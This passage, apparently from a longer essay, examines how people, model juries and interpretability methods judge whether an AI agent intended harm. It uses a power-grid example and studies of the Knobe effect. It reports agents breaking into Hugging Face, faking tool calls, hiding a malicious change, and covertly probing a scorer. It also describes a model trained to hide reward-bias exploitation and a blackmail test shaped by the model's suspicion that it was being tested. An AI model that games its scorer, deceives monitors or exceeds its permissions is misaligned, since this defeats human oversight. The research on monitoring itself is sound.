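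## How readers judge intention from a trace

A reader has to be able to recognise each of the signs discussed so far. The reader of a power-grid trace has to decide whether the agent intended the outage or merely foresaw it, and double effect requires that decision to be independent of how bad the outage was. Experiments suggest that people's judgments of intention often depend on how bad the outcome is.

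### The side-effect effect

Gilbert Harman suggested in 1976 that people's attitude to a side effect influences whether they think someone produced it intentionally. Knobe tested this in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003) with 78 people in a Manhattan park, who each read one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and starts the programme because he wants the profit. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

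Eighty-two percent of the people who read the first story said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% of those who read the second said he intentionally helped it. This asymmetry is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. It appears even though the chairman's aim, knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories.

A second experiment, with 42 people, used a battlefield story. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends his soldiers there, knowing that this will bring them into the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. In the first version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the second, 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, lists replications across other cases, cultures and age groups.

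Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame for the harm averaged 4.8, and praise for the help averaged 1.4. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggests that people may call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones because they give more blame than praise. The correlation alone can't establish this, since people might blame the chairman because they already think he acted intentionally. But the chairman stories differ only in whether the side effect was good or bad, so that difference must have influenced the answers somehow.

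### How disapproval makes the doctrine circular

Under double effect, a reader judges whether the agent intended a harm to help decide whether the act was permissible. If disapproving of the act makes the reader more likely to find an intention, this reasoning is partly circular. Delaney's "backsolving" is circular in the same way, but a philosopher who backsolves has at least decided that the act is wrong, while Knobe's participants may not have noticed any influence from their disapproval.

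Suppose two people read the trace of case A. One knows that the hospital's own generators could have powered it all night, and thinks the agent was reckless. The other believes the generators were broken. The state of the generators matters to proportionality, but not to whether the outage was a means. Yet if the first reader is like Knobe's participants, she will be more inclined to call the outage intentional. If she does, she will report that the agent failed two of the doctrine's conditions when she has evidence that it failed only one. The town might then shut down the agent for aiming at harm, when it only needed to correct the agent's information about the generators.

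Double effect applies only to bad side effects, so anyone who applies it to a trace is in the same position as the people who read about harm. The harm's influence on their judgment would probably distort case A more than case B, where the outage is part of the plan anyway.

### "Intentionally" and "intended"

One reply is that Knobe's question doesn't test the doctrine, which concerns what the agent intended. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and on Bratman's account a person can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. If Bratman is right, the 82% who said yes may have been correct, and the doctrine is unaffected. The instructions for a monitor should then avoid the word "intentionally", which invites the wrong judgement.

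The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman gave a different reply. They accept Knobe's claim about ordinary language, as he notes in his response to them, but doubt that it reveals the concept behind the word, because people may call the harm intentional to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. If so, people's underlying judgement could be sound even when the word they choose is misleading, but a town whose monitor reports only a label would not see that judgement.

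A third possibility is that people are noticing a real difference between the stories. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses Quillien and German's definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if the agent's attitude towards that outcome caused it. If the chairman had cared about the environment, he might have rejected the harmful programme, so his indifference helped to cause the harm. In the other story, he would have approved the programme whether or not he cared, so his attitude made no difference.

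But this definition picks out indifference as well as aims. With the utilities used earlier for case A, the agent loses 5 units by doing nothing. By rerouting line 7, it loses 0.1 units in effort plus whatever it loses from the harm. It therefore reroutes unless it counts the harm as a loss of more than 4.9 units, and it actually counts it as a loss of 1. An agent that cared twice as much about the harm would still reroute, but one that cared five times as much would not. Whether the agent's attitude made a difference, and so whether the harm was intended, would depend on which comparison the reader chose. Double effect deals with an agent that cares too little mainly through proportionality and the duty to minimise harm.

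Knobe himself says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". Defenders of double effect can define "intended" as they like and tell readers to apply the definition. To check whether a reader applies it, the town could write a version of case A in which rerouting line 7 restores the care home's power instead of cutting it. The plan has the same structure in both versions. A reader who calls the outage intended but the restoration unintended is responding to how bad the effect was.

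### People and models rating means and side effects

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* comes closer to the doctrine's question, because its participants judged whether an agent intended a harm. In the main experiment, 100 people each rated 16 short stories about mild harms. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily stop residents from using it. In some versions, Noor instead doesn't stop a colleague from renovating it. The table shows how much two other changes to the stories shifted people's ratings.

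| Change to the story | Intention rating | Permissibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, not a side effect | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Harm is avoidable, not inevitable | +0.33 | −0.24 |

Whether the harm was avoidable had a larger estimated effect than whether it was a means, even on the intention ratings. By the tests of intention described earlier, a side effect does not become intended just because the agent could have avoided it. There are two possible explanations, which the ratings can't distinguish. People may have disapproved more of causing an avoidable harm and raised their intention ratings to match, in which case changing "intentionally" to "intended" doesn't remove the problem. They may also have reasoned, sensibly, that someone who causes an avoidable harm is more likely to have wanted it.

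The stories also gave readers cues that a trace would not. The versions in which the harm was a means introduced it with phrases like "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities". Yet Noor's story raises the closeness problem. The builders need an empty park, but the residents' "inconvenience and disappointment", which the story includes in the harm, does not help improve the facilities. Some readers may have noticed this and rated intention low.

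GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave ratings that broadly followed people's, but when asked about intention they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. GPT-4 also wrote the stories. It could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions in one response, so the researchers had to make it write them separately. Both models date from 2023, so these failures are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

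### Models that share the side-effect effect

Models' moral judgements can differ from people's. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 gave the chairman in Knobe's story "a lot of blame" for the harm in every run. But it also gave him "a lot of praise" for the help in 516 of 520 runs, whereas Knobe's participants gave him hardly any.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor of text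 into an assistant. The gap in the table is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

| Reader | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Harmful, after | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |

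In an earlier experiment, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and their ratings showed a gap of 3.15. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but fine-tuning clearly gave all four models an asymmetry like the human one, and the largest model's was much bigger. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves the asymmetry latent and that training towards human preferences amplifies it.

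Replacing the activity at a single layer of the fine-tuned model with the original model's activity at that layer also removed nearly all of the gap from the three smaller models in the table. But removing the gap is not enough to make a model a good judge of intention. Before fine-tuning, Mistral rated both harmful and helpful side effects at about 3.6, and a model that rated everything 5 would have no gap. A useful monitor must also rate means higher than side effects, which this experiment didn't test.

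All of these models are much weaker than those a town would use as monitors in 2026, and no published study seems to have tested current frontier models on judging whether an agent's trace shows intended or merely foreseen harm. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, recreates both of Knobe's experiments on the side-effect effect for AI agents that simulate human participants, and evaluates whether they reproduce the asymmetry. A model that does well on that part of the benchmark responds much as Knobe's participants did, which is a reason to be careful about using it as a monitor.

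### A jury that had the reference answer

A reader can also fail because the material is hard to judge, even when disapproval plays no part. An example is the jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1, that Li and colleagues used to grade security analyses. The models judged whether the code had a vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. The jury graded each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect according to the majority vote on each question.

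The jury's accuracy on DeepSeek-14B was 42%, below the baseline of 53%, and its errors had a pattern. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers judged incorrect across three models, the jury graded only 4 incorrect, 27 partially correct and 3 correct. It graded 25 analyses incorrect in all, including 18 that the human reviewers had judged correct.

In one case, a model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The explanation was coherent, though, and the jury unanimously accepted it.

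Making the jury stricter didn't solve this. When the instructions required quoted evidence from the code for each condition of a vulnerability, the jury graded almost no analysis as correct. The task was at least partly feasible, since two people working from the same material agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either of them was only about 0.15.

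The test set deliberately overrepresented cases on which monitors make mistakes, so 42% does not estimate how often such a jury would be right in ordinary use. When the jury only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, it scored 66% on DeepSeek-14B, though the improvement over the 53% baseline could have been chance. The study also concerned code, not intention. A two-sentence trace about a power line is easier to follow than a memory error, but the jury had a reference answer to check against. A reader of case B has none, and experts on intention disagree about what the answer should be.

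The jury's failure also wasn't evidence that the reasoning it read was unfaithful. When Li and colleagues suppressed an internal pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This suggests that the pattern influenced the answers somewhat, but it doesn't prove that the written reasoning was faithful.

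In the second experiment, on false appeals to authority, the monitor made no mistakes, but its score could be matched without reading the reasoning. Seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model that carried the authority's influence failed, so the monitor's success did not show how the influence worked.

Tests of a monitor for intention should include cases where agents with different intentions send the same command. For example, in one version of case A, the agent writes that it wants the residents to suffer, but it sends the same command as the innocent agent.

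### How METR inferred a motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that would score the agents' work.

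The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. Several kinds of evidence supported their conclusion:

- The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they had little need to steal them.
- They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly.
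- Many were confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way.
- The attack grew out of joint projects to fool the scorer, and agents wrote about looking for clues to how it worked.

The inference did not depend on any single sentence in a trace. The motive also explained why agents kept looking after they had the answers, which the theft of answers did not explain.

One leading coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It sent other agents to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none. This resembles Anscombe's check on a claimed purpose, since an agent should give up a means once it stops believing the means will work. But METR points out that the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

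METR called its answers preliminary and was less confident in its understanding of this attack than of simpler incidents. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of them. These readers made mistakes, and METR found that they would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reviewing. One agent had hidden a malicious change behind an innocent description, and the reader's account didn't make the deception clear. A second reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

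METR worried that this made its picture of the agents' reasoning too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

This bias works in the opposite direction from the one Knobe found. His participants were too ready to call a harm intentional if they disapproved of it. A reader that adopts the agent's perspective is likely to accept the agent's account of what it was doing. In case B, such a reader might report that the agent "sent a signal to the reserve" without mentioning that the signal required an outage at a care home.

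In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes METR found were small tests, but they show that a command log isn't always safer evidence than the reasoning. METR didn't see agents take a comparable interest in manipulating their reasoning.

METR's conclusion was about the agents' main goal, but the intention condition also covers means. The agents used the break-in as a means whether they wanted answers or information about the scorer. A reader applying double effect would still have to decide which harms to Hugging Face were part of that means and which were side effects.

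### Flagging case A and clearing case B

A monitor produces a false positive when it flags an innocent trace and a false negative when it clears one it should have flagged. It can make either error on the power example.

The trace of case A contains the sentence "The care home is on line 7, so it will go dark". Here the agent noticed a consequence of its plan and wrote it down, which is what the town should want it to do. A reader might mistakenly flag the sentence because it mentions a harm, because a care home without power sounds terrible, or because the word "so" looks like a statement of purpose.

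Suppose the trace of case B reads: "The hospital loses power in four minutes. The reserve starts when sensor 3 reads zero. I will open switch 12 so that it does." The sensor is on the care home's main switchboard, and switch 12 feeds that switchboard. The trace mentions no people and no building except the hospital, so a reader without a wiring diagram would probably find no sign of intended harm.

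The table compares three questions a monitor could use to decide whether to flag a trace. For this comparison, the monitor should flag a trace if the agent used the outage as a means or wanted the residents to suffer. The last row is the version of case A in which the agent gains from the suffering but writes the same trace.

| Trace | Should the monitor flag it? | Does the trace mention the care home losing power? | Does it give that loss as a purpose? | Would the plan fail if a second line fed the care home's switchboard? |
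|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | No | Yes | No | No |
| Case B, original trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case B, sensor only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Case A, agent wants the suffering | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Readers who judge intention by whether the trace mentions the loss make both errors. They flag the innocent agent in case A and clear the agent that writes only about a sensor. They also flag the agent that wants the suffering, but only because they flag any agent that writes that trace.

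This would be a serious practical problem if cases like A were common. Suppose the town's agent causes 100 outages in a year, 99 like A and one like B. If every trace mentions the outage, a monitor that flags each mention will be wrong 99 times, and the engineers who check the flags will probably stop taking them seriously. If the trace in case B mentions only a sensor, all 99 flags will be false and the monitor will miss the one case it was built to catch.

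False positives can also lead to more false negatives later. If developers train agents to avoid the monitor's flags, the agent in case A can most easily do so by leaving out the sentence about the care home while still rerouting line 7. Readers would then lose evidence that helps them check whether the agent knew about the harm and tried to reduce it.

The question about the second line works better because it concerns the plan instead of the wording. It also leaves less room for disapproval to affect the answer, since an engineer can answer it without deciding whether the agent did wrong. But a monitor needs the wiring diagram to answer it and must use the diagram properly. Li and colleagues' jury had the relevant code and the reference answer but still accepted a false account of how the code worked.

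A "yes" to that question shows only that the plan needed the care home's supply to fail. Whether the agent intended harm to the residents depends on the reader's answer to the closeness problem. The monitor should therefore report what the plan needed separately from its verdict on what the agent intended, so that people with different views of closeness can use the same report.

Readers can't use any of the three questions to tell the two versions of case A apart. The versions have identical traces and plans, so even a perfect reader would have to judge them the same way.

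## Evidence from behaviour and internal states

The agents in the two versions of case A have the same trace, plan and command, but they would act differently if the hospital didn't need line 7. A town with a grid simulator can set up that situation in it and run the agent again. Researchers with access to the model can also edit its reasoning, or read and alter its internal activity.

### Changing the wiring

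In case B, the agent cuts the care home's supply so that the hospital's reserve starts. Suppose an engineer rewires the reserve to start by itself, and the agent knows this. If the agent then does not cut the care home's supply, it had wanted the outage only to start the reserve. If it still cuts the supply, it wanted something else from the outage.

This is good evidence that the outage was a means, as long as the agent understood the wiring. An agent that wrongly believed the switch would divert the care home's line to the hospital, as in case A, would also stop once the reserve started by itself, even though it regarded the outage as a side effect. Another run can separate these possibilities. In this run, a tree has just brought down the cable into the care home, and the reserve has not yet come on. An agent that was using the outage as a means can now wait for the reserve, but one that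 wanted to divert the line still has a reason to throw the switch.

The next change removes the harm and keeps the outage. Before the storm, the staff take the residents to a church hall with its own heating. The agent cuts the supply, the empty building goes dark and the reserve starts. An agent that needed only the outage has no reason to do more, but one that wanted the residents to suffer has a reason to switch off the hall's heating too. With the utilities used earlier, it would gain 1 unit from their suffering and lose 0.1 in effort.

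The table lists the predictions for agents that understand the wiring and maximise utility. For case A, the first change gives the hospital a reserve that starts automatically.

| Agent | Still acts if the hospital's power is secure? | Still acts if the care home is already dark? | Switches off the hall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | No | Yes | No |
| Case A, wants the suffering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
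| Case B | No | No | No |
| Case B, wants the suffering | Yes | No | Yes |

The scenario in which the care home is already dark distinguishes case A from case B, and therefore harm as a side effect from harm as a means. The scenarios with the secure hospital and the heated hall distinguish the two versions of case A, which no one could tell apart by reading the trace.

The heated hall also raises the closeness problem again. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* mentions a "test of failure" proposed by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Roughly, the test is whether the agent would count its action as a failure if the result did not occur. The ordinary agent in case B would not count a harmless outage as a failure, and Bennett's terror bomber and Foot's cavers would not think they had failed if their victims survived. On the strict view, this is good evidence that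 the agent did not intend the harm. FitzPatrick would reply that on the real night the residents were in the building, and the agent knowingly used an outage that constituted their loss of power.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base a definition of intention on comparisons like these. They start from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea that an agent intends an outcome if the agent would have no motive to act were that outcome already guaranteed.

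The full definition applies to a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions from observations. A setting is one way that the facts outside the agent's control might turn out. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables *O* in a setting *e* if there is a set *Y* ⊇ *O*, a group of settings for each variable in *Y* (with *e* in the groups for *O*), and an alternative policy π̂ such that:

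E[utility of π] ≤ E[utility of π̂, with each variable in *Y* keeping its value under π in its group of settings]

As in Definition 4.4, a further requirement excludes side effects: no smaller *Y*, and here no smaller group of settings, may satisfy the inequality.

Definition 4.4 identifies only which variable an agent intends to affect, such as whether the hospital has power. For the agent to intend a particular value of that variable, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require the value to be possible and the best available for the agent. Ward and colleagues argue that this gives the wrong answer for an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but one it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only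 when the user is asleep. If the definition uses the groups of settings, the algorithm intends the viewing only where its own choice brings it about.

This precision is a drawback when applying double effect. If lightning would have blacked out the care home anyway, an agent that threw the switch to black it out does not intentionally cause that night's outage. But a terror bomber whose bombs miss still acted with a bad intention. A monitor should therefore consider every setting the agent thought possible, not just the one that occurred.

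Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intent that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities, which a chain of thought rarely reveals. An experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that this test agrees with their utility-based definition if the agent chooses the best policy under every such intervention and switches only when the new policy is strictly better. An erratic agent doesn't meet the first condition. The experimenter's causal model must also match the agent's own.

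Neither version solves the problem of redescription. Like Definition 4.4, both class the residents' suffering in case B as unintended.

### What the tests on models found

The behavioural test works well on simple agents. In the video game CoinRun, the player collects a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on the game and then put the coin directly in front of it, but the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the same test it intended to get the coin.

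They then tried the test on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call the emergency number. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change suggests that the model had intended the user to get help. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" and explained that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". The model steered the user towards "monkey" first, and moved on once the user had said it. The test can therefore detect an intended means, although the means in this experiment was harmless.

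The most instructive result was a case in which the definition failed. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the instructions were for, or shifted its priorities from helpfulness to harmlessness. Telling the agent on the grid that "the care home is already dark" could cause a similar problem, because it holds an outcome fixed but may also remind the agent that people live there.

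These were single exchanges, but Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on larger sets of multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They credited a model with intending a helpful outcome if it chose a helpful option and then switched to another helpful option once the first outcome was guaranteed. The largest models approached perfect scores.

Another set of questions tested whether models intend unethical means. In one, a user wants a better job, but the only suitable one belongs to their superior. The model can suggest having an honest conversation or spreading rumours about the superior. The changed version of the question removes this obstacle, so the rumours are no longer necessary. A model that chooses the rumours only when they are useful counts as intending them as a means.

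Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intentions even though it typically chose the unethical option in both versions. An agent on the grid that cuts the care home's supply whether or not the reserve needs it would also score low. The experimenter therefore has to check what the agent does in each version as well as whether its behaviour changes. The questions also don't compare harm as a means with the same harm as a side effect, so they don't test the distinction that double effect relies on.

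Later work has mostly improved the method. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes taking a recorded run of an autonomous agent and generating similar scenarios in batches until there is enough evidence for or against intentional behaviour, or until the user's limit is reached. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing high-level actions rather than exact words. That suits the grid, where "open switch 12" and "isolate the care home" may describe the same act.

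*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes a score that combines purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and leaves further validation to future work. The score may help a developer decide how closely to supervise a system. It is unsuited to questions of double effect, because an agent that clearly foresees a harm would score higher for foresight whether or not it intended the harm.

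### Following a plan over a long task

When no simulator is available, a long task may supply the changes by itself. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists tracking success among the functional roles of intention, meaning that an agent checks whether its attempts to achieve what it intends have worked. A monitor can look for this and Bratman's other roles in the agent's log.

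Checking whether the harm occurred is the weakest of these signs. After sending its command, the agent in case A may read the care home's meter to find out whether the residents need help, while the agent in case B may read it to find out why the reserve hasn't started. Their next actions are more informative, because only the agent in B has to try again if the building still has power. Repeating the command once might only reflect a habit of retrying whatever fails. If the agent looks up a second feed and opens a different switch, the harm, or something very close to it, was probably part of the plan.

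The agent could have an innocent reason for refusing a mobile generator for the care home, such as a shortage of generators, so the town should compare the refusal with the agent's answer to a similar offer for the library. If the agent accepts help for every building except the one that must lose power for its plan to work, an innocent explanation becomes much less plausible.

Faults in the equipment can show how narrowly the agent's plan describes the outage. Suppose the sensor sticks and registers nothing although the residents' rooms are dark. An agent whose plan concerns the sensor will keep working on it, while an agent that wanted the residents to lose power will stop. This gives the strict view some evidence independent of the agent's wording. That evidence matters less to Chappell, who holds that an agent can't decide privately what its act amounts to.

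No published study seems to have tested whether language models track a harm in this way over a long task. Ward and colleagues' formal definition covers only a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. They leave sequences of decisions to future work. The coordinator that seemed to lose interest during the Hugging Face attack is a single, uncertain example.

### Editing the trace

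Changing an agent's environment shows what the agent responds to, but not whether a sentence in its chain of thought influenced its behaviour. An experimenter can test that by editing the sentence while keeping the environment the same.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 240 partial traces, each stopped before the agent had acted. The researchers made three versions of each trace by adding one sentence that supported the action the model currently favoured, asserted that its second choice was correct, or was neutral. They then made the model choose an action immediately in each of the 720 tests. The sentences that argued for the second choice changed the model's preferences mainly through their meaning, not by making the text longer.

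The edits' effect weakened as the trace went on (a correlation of −0.44). If an edit just before the command changes nothing, the stated purpose may have had no influence, or it may have already influenced the model earlier in the trace. An experimenter who wants to test "so that the reserve starts" should therefore change it where it first appears and let the model regenerate the rest of the trace.

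Deletion is another option. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, measure how much a sentence *s* in an agent's history supports an action *a*. Part of their score is the fall in the action's log probability when they remove the sentence:

Drop(*s*) = log P(*a* | history) − log P(*a* | history without *s*)

The method adds a second term for how well the sentence supports the action by itself. In one of its eight test cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The model was Llama-3.1-70B. None of the cases described involves double effect, but the method extends easily to the power example.

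Suppose that deleting "so that the reserve starts" from case B's trace lowers the probability of the cut from 90% to 30%. The drop is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1 with natural logarithms, so the stated purpose affected the decision. In case A, the sign of the drop is more informative. Deleting "so it will go dark" should make the agent more willing to reroute line 7 if it counts the outage as a reason against doing so, which gives a negative drop, and less willing if it wants the residents to suffer, which gives a positive one. The deletion may have no effect if the agent is indifferent to the residents or can still see from its map that the care home is on line 7.

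This applies the idea of fixing an outcome to the agent's information about the harm. It could distinguish the two versions of case A, but no one seems to have tried it.

Changing an agent's instructions is a less reliable way to discover how its words affect its actions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports experiments on models that bid in auctions. Telling them to adopt a risk-seeking persona increased aggressive language by 60 percentage points, but their bids stayed about the same. Within individual runs, however, a stated plan predicted the direction of the bid. So an instruction from the town to "put residents first" may add caring language to a trace without changing the switching, even if the trace describes the agent's plan accurately.

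### Reading and changing activations

Editing a chain of thought can't remove a purpose that the agent never wrote down, but that purpose may still leave signs in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. Its plain-language companion, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these concepts to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

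Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter what the model is likely to write, now or later. For layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where *h* stands for the activations, *t* is the current position in the text and *t′* is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and a thousand varied prompts, so that the result reflects a general readiness to use a word and not the demands of one sentence. Applying the lens to a particular moment gives a ranked list of words.

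Swapping the concepts can change the model's answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the prompt never mentions it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another example, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the patterns for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its decision. A plan the model hasn't written down can therefore drive its choice, and researchers can sometimes find and change that plan.

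The lens can also detect a standing aim. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even for ordinary prompts such as a multiplication, but never in a model without the hidden aim. This is encouraging for case A, where an agent that wants the residents to suffer has no extra step to write down. But other researchers had deliberately trained this aim into the model, and Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for.

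The method has a serious limitation for double effect. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as treating the model's active concepts as an unstructured collection, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. On the grid, a list containing "hospital", "outage" and "residents" would fit both case A and case B, which differ only in how the outage is related to the hospital's power. The lens also misses the model's automatic processing. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed a model's answers to questions about a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit could likewise bypass the concepts the lens reads.

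### Foresight in the activations

Even a clear internal representation of the residents' suffering would not show that the agent intended it. An agent that merely foresees a harm also has to represent it, and a conscientious agent may represent it more strongly than a callous one. Treating the word "suffering" in the lens output as evidence of intent would repeat the error of flagging case A because its trace mentions the outage.

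Researchers who look for deception have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, describes tests of whether a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) detects an intention to deceive or merely the presence of false statements. In these tests, a model translates or paraphrases deceptive text as a harmless task. If the probe still indicates deceptive intent, it is responding to the content. A similar test for intended harm would use cases A and B, keeping the building, residents and length of outage the same. If a probe gives both cases the same score, it has detected the harm, or the foresight of it, and not the intention.

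Altering the representation would be more informative. Researchers could weaken the pattern that represents the residents' suffering just before the agent in case A decides. The agent should then become more willing to reroute line 7 if it had been treating the suffering as a reason not to, and less willing if it had wanted the suffering. Researchers would also need to weaken unrelated patterns to the same degree for comparison, because any damage to the model might change its decision. In Li and colleagues' experiment on security analyses, suppressing random patterns changed some verdicts too.

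In case B, the agent may see the suffering as a drawback and still use the outage, so the experimenters would have to alter the link between the outage and the reserve. The lens can't isolate that link. None of the published experiments here separates intended from merely foreseen harm, whether by changing the scenario, editing the trace or altering activations.

### When the model suspects a test

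A capable model may recognise that a changed scenario is an experiment. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. In its reasoning, the model wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Its activations contained concepts such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and related concepts, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

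Good behaviour in a simulated storm may partly reflect the agent's belief that no one will get hurt. This belief could also distort the comparison between scenarios. A reserve that starts automatically is ordinary equipment, but a blackout on the day every resident has left may look staged. If the agent behaves differently when the residents are away, the reason could be that it suspects a test.

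The town can make its simulations more realistic, or use real nights when the wiring happened to differ. Researchers can in principle remove a model's suspicion, but doing so also changes the model they are testing. In the blackmail study, the altered model treated the shutdown as real and still refused to blackmail in 167 of 180 runs, often on ethical grounds. The other 13 runs, in which it attempted blackmail, show what it could do under that belief, but not what the unaltered model had secretly intended in the original runs.

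### Whether repeated runs share an intention

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so running an agent again may produce a different plan. If an agent decided by coin toss whether to cut the supply, then in a quarter of paired runs it would cut the supply in the original scenario and leave it alone in the changed one. Any one of those pairs would look like evidence that the agent used the outage as a means.

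Repeating the test solves this part of the problem. If the agent cuts the supply in 90 of 100 runs when the reserve needs the outage, and in 5 of 100 when it doesn't, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Ward and colleagues likewise measure how consistently a model adapts over many examples. But these figures describe the model's general tendency, and the town may want to know what the agent intended on the night of the storm.

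Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why a model's behaviour can fail to match its internal state. Someone asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, it reveals a 7. If the experimenter removes all randomness until the final answer, the model is in the same state in every run before it answers. It may still reveal different numbers, so it can't have settled on a different number in each run beforehand. Similarly, if someone asks the grid agent in the morning why it cut the supply, it may come up with the explanation only when asked.

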